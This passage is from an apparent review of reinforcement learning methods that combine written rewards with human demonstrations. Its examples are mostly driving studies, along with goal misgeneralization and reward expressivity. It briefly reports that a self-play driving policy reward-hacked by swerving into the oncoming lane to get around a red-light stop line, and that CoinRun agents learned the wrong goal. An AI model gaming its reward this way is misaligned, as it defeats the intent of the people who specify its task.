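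Guo and colleagues used the recordings to estimate how promising each state was and turned that estimate into a potential. They set the estimate to zero in states far from the recordings so that arbitrary values there would not affect learning. In simulation, their method did better than all eight alternatives on the four new shapes. On a real arm, with 25 attempts per shape, it succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time. In these experiments the reward defined success exactly, so there was no reason to preserve anything in the demonstrations that hindered success.

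In the tailgating conflict, this order of priority would make the car keep its distance from small cars even in states where the expert was recorded tailgating. That would be an improvement if the expert tailgated by mistake, but a failure if the teacher wanted the car to tailgate.

Another option is to ask how good the demonstrations are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes T-REX, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked roughly by quality and can outperform the people who supplied them. But according to the paper, such rankings are often hard to get because demonstrators may be good at different things.

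### Treating the reward as evidence

A third approach treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as a literal statement of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued for this in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there, so it is good evidence about what they want in those situations and weak evidence about others.

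They assumed that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp( β E[ *w*\* · φ(ξ) ] ).

Here *w̃* is the list of weights in the written reward, *w*\* is the list the designer has in mind, and φ(ξ) is the feature totals of an episode ξ. The average is over episodes in which the robot follows the written reward in the training environment. A larger β means more trust in the designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of *w*\* from *w̃*.

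In one example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps contain no lava, and the designer forgets to include it in the reward. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot treats both as equally plausible. It then samples several plausible rewards and chooses a path that does well even under the least favourable of them. On new maps with 5 per cent lava, these robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the designer's reward literally.

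Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a drawback of this caution: their robot would avoid anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. The method performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier that might mistake lava for the target. It also assumes that rewards are linear in the features, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which they considered a bottleneck for more complex environments.

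The tailgating conflict could disappear under this reading. Suppose the teacher tested the penalty in a simulator that contained only lorries. "Don't tailgate" and "don't tailgate lorries" would have led to the same driving there, so the reward would be no evidence against tailgating small cars. The learner could then rely on the expert's demonstrations for small cars. The conflict would remain if the simulator had included them.

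Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gave a simple approximation that treats the written reward as a source of demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave under that reward in training, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations of that behaviour.

This approximation would be wrong for a reward that its writer left incomplete on purpose. For example, a policy trained only on collision and shoulder penalties might use all three lanes equally. The pretend demonstrations would then show no lane preference, and would be evidence against the right-lane preference in the real ones. Inverse Reward Design assumes that the written reward nearly produces the intended behaviour by itself, but a teacher who uses SHAIL expects the demonstrations to supply what the reward leaves out.

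### Hedging between the two

If neither source is clearly right, a learner can allow for either being correct. When both are correct, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining them reduces the uncertainty about the true reward whenever their ambiguities are complementary. When they contradict each other, Bayes' rule can break down because every candidate reward makes one of the two sources very improbable. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) warned in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that rescaling these tiny probabilities is likely to produce garbage.

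Their illustration is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and keep giving in. They proposed a method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, that starts with one reward learned from each source:

1. Pick a random proportion, such as 30 per cent for one reward and 70 per cent for the other.
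2. Simulate episodes in that proportion, some from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. Find a single reward that explains the whole mixture.
4. Repeat with new proportions to get a range of plausible rewards.

They proved that every reward in this range leads to behaviour whose average feature totals lie between those of the two originals. If one driver tailgates 20 per cent of the time and the other never does, every policy in the range tailgates between 0 and 20 per cent of the time. If neither driver ever collides, no policy in the range does either. Measured by the true reward, every policy in the range does at least as well as the worse of the two originals.

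That guarantee is weak for a teacher who knows the expert is right, since the learner may still give up some of the expert's behaviour. It is more useful when the learner can ask questions later. In a small simulated kitchen, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave an agent one reward for cake and another for toast. Cake and toast both start with dough, so the sensible plan is to make dough and wait until the agent knows more. Their method was among the least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, although the agent sometimes did nothing.

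Similarly, a car that followed a small car at a safe distance would keep both options open until the teacher explained whether it was meant to learn tailgating. For future work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested replacing one of the input rewards with a policy learned by imitation, so that the method could combine a written reward directly with demonstrations.

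## How differently do policies with equal reward behave?

Policies that earn the highest possible reward can still differ in ways that matter to the teacher, because the reward may not capture everything the teacher wants. An expert's demonstration may therefore be useful even for choices that don't affect the reward, such as which lane a car uses on an empty road.

The objection is right if the reward covers everything the teacher cares about. But the teacher leaves things out of a shaping reward on purpose, so whether the objection holds depends on how much those things matter in practice. Researchers can test this by training policies that earn about the same reward and comparing them on something the reward doesn't measure. Trained networks rarely earn exactly the same reward, so most of the evidence comes from policies whose rewards are close. Much of it concerns simulated driving, where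 large collections of recorded traffic show what people did in the same situations.

### Simple rewards added to imitation

Several driving studies have combined recordings with a written reward, as Judah and colleagues did on their simulated highway. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) proposed Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, which adds a designer-written reward to a method that learns from recorded drivers. They presented the added reward as a way to specify prior knowledge and proved that it preserves the imitation method's convergence guarantees. In a test where learned policies drove every car in the scene, the policies with the added reward did better than ordinary imitation, both in single cars' actions and in the traffic patterns that form when many cars interact. Bhattacharyya and Wulfe (2020) described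 the method again in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, with experiments on recordings of real highway traffic.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a similar way on a larger scale. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures by more than 38 per cent. This fits Judah and colleagues' reason for writing a reward, that a rule against collisions also applies where recordings are scarce.

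These studies show what a reward adds to recordings. To test the objection, researchers have to train a driver on the reward alone and see how it drives.

### Who gives way at a junction

One way to train such a driver is *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive the cars in a simulation and learn from their encounters by reinforcement learning. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The policy earned points for reaching waypoints, keeping near the centre of the lane, pointing along it and staying in motion. It lost points for hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road, crossing a red light, and accelerating, braking or cornering too hard, but the reward had no term for giving way.

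They then set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts, each between a car on the main road and a car facing a stop line on a side road. The two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. None collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the other car, the reverse of what the road markings require. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

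Both results follow from the reward. One car has to give way to avoid the collision penalty, but the penalty is zero whichever car does. Copies of the same policy can therefore settle on any shared rule, but a human driver would follow a different one. When the side-road copy went first, a person on the main road would have expected to go first too. The learned car might still have braked in time, but Sisask and colleagues tested it only against its own copies.

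The policy treated pedestrians in a similar way. When someone stood waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14 per cent of the tests, drove in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent, and passed behind them in the other 71 per cent. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision just as stopping does, and the reward did not distinguish between the two.

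Some traffic customs emerged without a reward term of their own. In 127 of 128 tests where a car had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane, it changed to the correct lane first. This is probably because turning across another lane risks a collision and loses some of the reward for good lane position. The reward did not specify when to change lanes, though. The policy moved over early and gradually for about 90 per cent of right turns, but only one to three seconds before the junction for left turns.

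The obvious remedy is to penalise cars for failing to give way, but Sisask and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car had yielded at a stop line. They suggested learning such behaviour from human recordings, which contain many examples of it.

Their policy also showed reward hacking in another simulator. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had used the oncoming lane to get around the end of the stop line, where the penalty didn't apply. The problem in the junction tests was different, because there the reward just didn't favour either of two ways of avoiding a crash.

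### The same success rate from two kinds of driver

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, made the most direct comparison. They trained one policy by self-play on a reward alone, and others on the same reward plus a small amount of recorded driving. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic.

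They used the recorded driving in two stages:

1. They fitted a policy τ, called the *anchor*, to the recorded actions by ordinary imitation, and then froze it.
2. They trained the driving policy π by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor.

The second stage minimised

[ loss from the reward ] + λ E[ KL( τ(· | *o*) ‖ π(· | *o*) ) ],

where *o* is what the car observes, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the anchor is fixed, making this divergence small is the same as making the anchor's actions probable under π. The penalty therefore resembles SHAIL's term for fitting the demonstrations, with one important difference. SHAIL uses the expert's own actions in recorded states, while this penalty uses the anchor's guesses in whatever states the learner reaches. The guesses cover far more situations than the recordings do, but some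 of them will be wrong.

The researchers tested one car controlled by a learned policy in each of 10,000 unseen scenes, while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Measure | Reward only | Reward and 30 minutes of recorded driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Collided with another road user | 2.7% | 2.0% |
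| Caused the collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The two policies succeeded equally often but failed in different ways. The one trained on the reward alone caused three times as many collisions, while the one also trained on human data left the road more than twice as often. The reward deducts one point for either failure, so the two policies score almost the same. A teacher who would much rather see a car mount the kerb than hit someone would prefer the policy trained with human data.

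The realism score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark. The score compares many simulated runs of a scene with what the recorded road users did, using features such as speed, distance from other vehicles and position on the road. Thirty minutes of recorded driving, or 0.04 per cent of the dataset, raised this score, and adding more recordings did not raise it further.

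The clearest difference was in pace. Policies trained with human data took an average of 64 steps (6.4 seconds) to finish an episode, compared with 38 for the reward-only policy. The reward-only cars followed roughly the same routes as people but ran far ahead of them. On average they were 13.3 metres from the person's recorded position along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres to the side. With human data, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The researchers' videos show the reward-only cars driving very fast and swerving around other vehicles, while those trained with human data kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

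Like most reinforcement learning, the training discounted later rewards. This made an early arrival worth more, so the haste wasn't an arbitrary choice among tied policies. Without discounting, an arrival is worth one point whenever it happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the point would be worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Cornelisse and colleagues described the resulting rush as an undesirable side effect, since people want to arrive on time rather than as soon as physically possible. Part of the difference between the two drivers therefore came from a preference that the training method introduced and the human data counteracted.

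The reward-only policy's crashes were also more violent. Its largest change in speed at impact was 14.8 metres per second, compared with 7.4 for a policy with human data. The study also reports that the change in speed exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23 per cent of the reward-only policy's at-fault collisions, against 2 per cent for the other policy. These figures may not be exact, because the reported average for the reward-only policy is 2.1 metres per second. If 23 per cent of its collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour and 62 per cent exceeded 5, as reported, the average would be at least 2.4.

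A policy can also resemble people closely and still drive badly. Cornelisse and colleagues tested an imitation model that other researchers had trained on the whole dataset, about 52 days of driving. It had the highest realism score of the three, 0.755, but completed only 65 per cent of the scenes and caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of them.

Recorded traffic is an imperfect substitute for human drivers, since a recorded car doesn't brake when the car driven by the learned policy does something unexpected. The study therefore counts at-fault collisions separately. It leaves open whether the improvement would carry over to real roads.

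### What larger and smaller studies found

Two years earlier, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried a similar method with an even simpler reward. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed it after a crash. Without discounting, a policy's average reward is the share of cars that arrive, so two policies earn equal reward exactly when their arrival rates are equal.

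On the 200 training scenes, a policy trained with the reward alone and one trained with 30 minutes of human data added performed almost the same when copies of one policy drove every car. Both had arrival rates of 93.4 per cent, and their collision rates were 4 and 3 per cent. When the policies drove among recorded human traffic instead, the reward-only policy collided in 24.2 per cent of runs and the other in 10.1 per cent. Their arrival rates were 72.8 and 83.8 per cent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested that one reason self-play can produce such policies is that a car surrounded by copies of itself can safely drive much closer to them than people would find comfortable or could react to.

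The absolute gap between reward-only and human-anchored drivers was much smaller in the 2026 study. On unseen scenes with recorded traffic, human data lowered the collision rate from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent in the earlier study and from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent in the 2026 study. The later policies were trained for 20 billion steps rather than 140 million, and their reward explicitly penalised collisions. Other work had also made self-play more reliable by then. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites agents trained on thousands of Waymo scenes that reached more than 99 per cent of their goals.

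So practice and a slightly fuller reward can prevent most crashes with human traffic, even without human data, but they did not make the 2026 driver travel at a human pace.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large model trained on the full Waymo dataset. It penalised the learner for departing from this model and also rewarded each action according to how probable it was under the model. The collision rate was 3.8 per cent without the anchor and 3.6 per cent with it, and the share of cars leaving the road also hardly changed. But the average distance between a person's recorded positions and the closest of the policy's simulated runs fell from 12.7 metres to 4.1. Two policies with nearly the same safety record could therefore differ greatly in how well they predicted where a person would drive.

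Chang and colleagues also tested the 2024 method, which raised the realism score only from 0.710 to 0.716, while their own method reached 0.741. This conflicts somewhat with the later finding that 30 minutes of driving is enough. The studies used different simulators and amounts of practice, so it is still unclear how much human data a learner needs.

### Human-like driving without human data

Some self-play drivers have come close to human behaviour by training on a reward alone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of people. The policy scored 0.62 on the 2023 version of the realism benchmark, higher than several methods that had learned from human data. On the same scale, cars that never move score 0.50 and the recorded human drivers score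 0.72.

The result in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the claim that reward-only drivers behave unlike people. The researchers trained their policy at Applied Intuition, where SPACeR also originated, using real maps but no human demonstrations. Its cars scored 0.740 for realism on the 2024 version of the benchmark, while SPACeR, the best self-play method with a human anchor in their comparison, scored 0.741. The new policy's cars also collided far less often, in 0.6 per cent of cases.

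Both results suggest that a driver can seem human without learning from recordings. They are weaker evidence about short rewards, because both systems used long ones that already covered much of what a demonstration would show about ordinary driving. The Apple team's reward had ten terms, which covered lane position, direction of travel, comfort, reversing and stop lines as well as goals and collisions. TerraZero penalised breaches of the main traffic rules, including driving the wrong way in a lane.

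Wu and colleagues reported that their policy drove correctly in left-hand traffic without explicit supervision. A penalty for driving against the lane largely explains this. The map records each lane's direction, so a policy that avoids the penalty keeps left where traffic keeps left. If the reward had covered only goals and collisions, it would have given the policy no reason to prefer either side.

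An overall realism score can also hide individual differences. In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues' cars came within 6.1 metres of the recorded paths on average, while SPACeR's came within 4.1. Wu and colleagues' simulated pedestrians and cyclists scored 0.688 for realism, while SPACeR's scored 0.729. The right mixture of behaviours may be enough for a traffic simulator, but not for a learner that has to copy one particular driver.

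A small change in the reward can also change how the Apple policy drives. The network receives the weights of its own reward as an input, so an operator can alter them after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of weights on several scenes and found that the preference for driving up to half a metre left or right of the lane's centre was the weight that best explained the different routes. A car with a bias to the right tended to pick the left lane, where it could keep further from the edge of the road.

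During training, the weight on lane position never exceeded 0.0075, while the weight on collisions went up to 3. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because a car earns the lane reward at every step and rarely incurs the collision penalty. But when two lanes are equally safe, the collision penalty is the same for both, so the lane reward determines which one the car prefers.

### Partners with different habits

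At a junction, a driver's best action depends on what the other driver will do. The same is true of cooperative games, where researchers can safely watch a learner play with real people. Earlier experiments with levers and the card game Hanabi showed that self-play agents from separate training runs often fail to coordinate with one another.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn joint points for each soup they deliver. In a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks block each other if they walk in opposite directions, but they do equally well if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Agents trained by self-play scored highly with their own copies and noticeably worse with people. Agents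 trained with a model of human play, learned from recorded games, did better with people.

Later work showed that agents can learn to cooperate with people without using human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a varied group of self-play cooks, using different random starts and saving copies from several stages of training. They then trained a new cook to work with all of them. It did better with people than both ordinary self-play agents and agents that had practised with a model of human play. Training with varied partners gave the new cook practice at recognising a partner's habits and adjusting to them, although it didn't show the cook which conventions people use.

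That strategy depends on having time to adjust. A cook who bumps into a partner loses a few seconds and can go round the other way next time, but two cars meeting at a junction may have only one chance. Cornelisse and colleagues report that researchers working on the strategy game Diplomacy produced agents that coordinated better with people by penalising departures from a model of human play. Cornelisse and colleagues later used the same approach for driving.

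### Goals that look alike in training

Two policies can also behave identically throughout training and differ only when the surroundings change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" therefore led to the same movements and reward.

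The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They were pursuing the wrong one of two goals that the same behavior had always achieved before.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it for reaching the coin wherever the coin was, but the training levels did not separate the two policies. Demonstrations from those levels would not have separated them either, because an expert who wanted the coin would also have run to the right-hand end. The teacher had to show the learner a different situation, either in the demonstrations or during reinforcement learning. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often.

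That remedy requires someone to think of moving the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more automatic approach, tested in small grid worlds. It favours training levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that always runs to the end falls short when the coin has moved, so it trains on such levels more often, even if they are rare. Agents trained this way were less likely to pursue the wrong goal than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, although the methods did not always find the ideal policy.

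### When any maximising policy will do

The objection holds when nothing outside the reward depends on which policy the learner picks. The junction tests nearly meet this condition. In a warehouse where copies of one policy drive every vehicle, it would make no difference if vehicles from the side aisles always went first, so having an expert demonstrate the usual rule would be wasted effort.

If one person drove through the same warehouse, the choice would matter, even though the reward and the policy's score with copies of itself would stay the same. The teacher would have to know who else uses the space and what they expect, which can't be learned from a self-play score. Testing the policy with partners it didn't train with can reveal the problem, as the recorded traffic did in 2024. For the coin, the corresponding test is a level unlike those in training.

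Pace and following distance can matter even when conventions match, because a passenger may care about them on an empty road. A teacher could try to add each of these preferences to the reward, as the Apple team did, or record a driver who already has them.

Recording human driving takes the driver's time, and training on the recordings can also make a policy perform worse. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy completed 96.7 per cent of scenes with no human data, but only 94.1 per cent with ten minutes of it. With 30 minutes, the completion rate recovered, but the policy still left the road more often and took longer to arrive than it did without human data, so someone who wanted only quick arrivals would have done better without the recordings.

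## Can a reward be written that leaves only one policy?

A teacher who knows exactly what an expert would do can write a reward that only the expert's policy maximises. The simplest one gives 1 point whenever the learner takes the expert's action and nothing otherwise. Over a 200-step driving episode, an expert who never randomises collects 200 points. A policy that takes a different action in a state the expert reaches loses a point each time, so its average is lower. Any policy that ties with the expert's differs from it only in states the expert never reaches.

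This looks like a counterexample to Judah and colleagues' claim, because it works for every deterministic expert.

### A reward for copying

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give a general version. The teacher lists the acceptable actions for each state, then gives 0 points for an action on the list and −1 for any other. The optimal policies are exactly those that take only listed actions. They also prove the converse, that the optimal policies of any reward can be described by such lists.

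In the example of ten traffic situations, the two penalties amount to listing every free lane in each situation, which leaves 11,664 policies. Listing only the expert's position in each situation would leave only the expert's policy. For this reason, Skalse and Abate called expressing a single deterministic policy "rather trivial".

But those ten lists are the expert's policy, and a teacher who can write them could give them to the machine directly. A teacher who has recordings of only six situations can't fill in the other four lists, so 5⁴ = 625 policies remain. Adding the two penalties cuts that number to between 16 and 81, depending on which situations are missing.

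The copying reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. A policy that differs from the expert's in one situation scores the same whether it picks the middle lane or drives into another car. Skalse and Abate preferred a stricter test, in which a reward must rank all policies correctly, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy.

### When a short reward is enough

Some expert policies are simple enough for a short reward to single them out. The expert in the ten situations keeps to the right lane and moves to the middle when a car is in the way. If the teacher keeps the two penalties and adds a bonus of 0.02 points for the right lane and 0.01 for the middle lane, only the expert's policy gets the highest score.

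This is a better counterexample than the copying reward, because the teacher writes two extra numbers instead of ten lists. It works because the teacher knows that the expert ranks the lanes in a fixed order. Three lanes have only six possible orders, so that assumption rules out nearly all of the 11,664 penalty-free policies. Choosing among the six takes about 2.6 bits of information, compared with 13.5 for the 11,664. A learner that made the same assumption could identify the order from two recordings, one on a clear road and one with the expert's favourite lane occupied.

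The sizes of the bonuses still matter if the learner is imperfect. On a clear road, a policy that takes the right lane 99 per cent of the time and the shoulder 1 per cent averages 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.0098 points, while a policy that always takes the left lane gets zero. A teacher who puts safety before lane preference would rank the second policy higher. Smaller bonuses would correct this ranking, but a policy that used the shoulder rarely enough would still score above zero. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in special cases, no single reward can rank all policies by one objective and use a second only to break ties.

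### Experts who randomise

An ordinary reward can't single out an expert who randomises, because the actions in the mixture must tie. The result is different if the learner also gets a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Such a learner chooses actions in proportion to their exponentiated value:

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp( Q(*s*, *a*) ),

where Q includes later rewards and later entropy bonuses.

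For this learner, the logarithm of the expert's policy is a reward that reproduces the policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short proof. The value of a state for such a learner is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. If the reward is

R(*s*, *a*) = log π_E(*a* | *s*),

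where π_E is the expert's policy, and later states have value zero, then exp(Q) is just π_E(*a* | *s*). These probabilities add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so every state does have value zero. The learner therefore takes each action with the expert's probability.

Suppose an expert on a two-lane road takes the right lane 70 per cent of the time and the left lane 30 per cent. The rewards are log 0.7 = −0.36 and log 0.3 = −1.20, and exponentiating them gives back 70 and 30 per cent. The method works only if the expert gives every action some probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

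A learner without the entropy bonus would misuse this reward by always taking the right lane and by preferring places where the expert is predictable. It loses at least 0.36 points per step on an open road, but almost nothing on a stretch where the expert nearly always does the same thing.

With the entropy bonus, every reward has a single best policy, even a reward that contains little information about the expert. If the penalty in the ten situations is 1 point, the best policy on a clear road takes each lane 26.8 per cent of the time and each shoulder 9.8 per cent. The bonus removes the ties but adds no information about which lane the expert prefers. The log-policy reward contains that information, but only because its writer started with the expert's probabilities.

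### Why random numbers also break ties

A reward function whose values are drawn at random from a continuous range almost always has a single best policy. If two policies have different occupancy measures, one visits some state-action pair more than the other. With the rewards for all other pairs fixed, the two policies tie at exactly one value of that pair's reward, and the probability of drawing that value is zero. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the probability that any two with different occupancy measures tie is also zero.

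Drawing a reward at random therefore produces a unique best policy. Adding tiny random amounts to the penalties in the ten situations also produces one, but it is no more likely to be the expert's policy than any other penalty-free policy.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) showed in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that, in longer problems, drawing each entry of the reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 can make some policies optimal more often than others.

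This can happen on a small road map with three routes. One follows a motorway for two stretches. The other two share the road into a town and then take different streets. If every stretch gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the motorway is the best route 38 per cent of the time and each town route is best 31 per cent of the time. The town routes share a stretch, so a low reward there lowers the total for both.

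### Behaviour that no reward can single out

The copying reward shows that a reward can single out one deterministic policy in the states the expert visits, but a reward can't always single out a set of policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, could make a chosen set of policies optimal and every other policy worse.

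Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. In a driving version, a car passes two toll plazas, each with a left and a right booth, and the teacher wants it to use each side once, in either order. Let the rewards be *a* and *b* for the left and right booths at the first plaza, and *c* and *d* at the second.

| Booths used | Total reward | Acceptable? |
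|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Right, then left | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Left both times | *a* + *c* | No |
| Right both times | *b* + *d* | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies get the highest total, M. The unacceptable totals then add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so each must equal M too. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

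The teacher could avoid this problem by including the first booth in the description of the second state, so that the reward can penalise using the same side twice. For deterministic policies, the teacher could also count left and right booths in two separate scores and require each to be at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses the same kind of example in its study of rewards with more than one component.

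Abel and colleagues checked how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each condition, and in nearly every condition some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have a suitable reward.

These failures mostly concern teachers who would accept several policies, so they don't support the claim about a single target policy. In Abel and colleagues' one example with a single target policy, two policies differ only in a state that the car can't reach.

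They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It lists every policy that differs from an acceptable policy by a single action, then uses linear programming to find a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every policy on the list. For the expert in the ten situations, the list would have 10 × 4 = 40 entries. The computation is fast, but the teacher has to supply the policy that the machine is meant to learn.

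In one test, the researchers used the algorithm on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Learners trained on the computed reward quickly found one of them. Learners trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different policies. The usual reward correctly rewarded the goal and penalized the fire but didn't specify that much caution.

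### Learning the reward from the expert

If the teacher can't write a reward that singles out the expert, a machine might infer one by inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). This method has the reverse problem, because many rewards make the same policy optimal. Even unlimited recordings of the expert in the ten situations would not rule out any of the four rewards in the following table.

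| Reward | Deterministic policies that maximise it |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 9,765,625 |
| Penalties for shoulders and occupied lanes | 11,664 |
| The same penalties, plus small bonuses for the right and middle lanes | 1 |
| 1 point for the expert's choice | 1 |

Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, including the expert's. An algorithm that searches only for a reward that makes the expert optimal may therefore return one that contains no information about the expert.

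A stronger assumption removes some candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* considers an expert who takes every optimal action with some probability. On a clear road, this expert would use all three lanes if they were equally good, so always taking the right lane would be evidence against the first two rewards in the table. The inference fails if the lanes are equally good and the expert keeps right out of habit.

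Even with this assumption and unlimited data, many rewards remain possible. The table below lists the main ways to change a reward without changing what a learner does.

| Change to the reward | Does a learner that maximises reward behave the same? | Does a learner with an entropy bonus behave the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes | No |
| Make a bad action worse | Yes | No |
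| Add a potential-based reward | Yes | Yes |
| Move reward between possible next states, keeping the average for each action | Yes | Yes |
| Change rewards for events that can't happen from the starting states | Yes, wherever it can go | Yes, wherever it can go |

The second learner is more sensitive because its probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. An expert who behaves like this learner therefore reveals more about the reward. If each episode is a single choice, the driver who takes the right lane 70 per cent of the time must value it log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points more than the left. An expert who always took the right lane would show only that it was at least as good as the left.

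The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner will drive on the same road, because the candidate rewards all lead to the same behaviour there. To pick one, van der Laan and colleagues add a *normalisation*, such as fixing the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. The driver's rewards could then be 0.85 for the right lane and zero for the left, or zero for the right and −0.85 for the left. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the analyst has to choose the reference action on other grounds.

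### Using a learned reward on a new road

Rewards that lead to the same driving on one road can lead to different driving on another. Suppose a lane change succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a dry road, and staying in lane earns 0.8 points. One reward gives 1 point for attempting the change, whatever happens. Another gives 1.25 points if the change succeeds and nothing if it fails. On the dry road, an attempt earns an average of 1 point under either reward, which is more than staying in lane earns.

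On an icy road where only half the attempts succeed, the first reward still averages 1 point, but the second averages 0.625. If nothing else depends on the choice, a learner with the first reward tries to change lanes and a learner with the second stays in its lane. Other pairs of numbers would keep the dry-road average at 1 and produce any average on ice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves the general result that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the learned reward could be almost anything.

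That result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. Judah and colleagues' shaping rewards depend only on the current state and action, which rules out this ambiguity. But van der Laan and colleagues show that another remains. The log-policy reward gives the same differences in value between policies as the expert's true reward, but in general only if the environment's responses and the discount factor stay the same.

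The proof that the log-policy reward reproduces the expert's policy doesn't depend on how the road responds, so the learner copies the expert on every road and in every vehicle, even when this causes a collision. Suppose the expert drives a car and pulls out from behind a slow van three steps before it would hit it. A learner driving a lorry that needs five steps to change lanes would start at the same moment and hit the van. If it were trained with a collision penalty, it would learn to start earlier.

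A written shaping reward can therefore be more useful than a reward that fits the expert perfectly. The penalty leaves the choice of lane open, but it still describes something the teacher wants after the vehicle changes. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit. A set of acceptable policies may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

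### Choosing among the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli sorted methods for using inferred rewards in a new environment into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that explains the expert's behavior and treat it as the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall across the candidate rewards, which can make the learner too cautious and can be hard to compute. Average-case methods choose the policy with the smallest average shortfall over those candidates.

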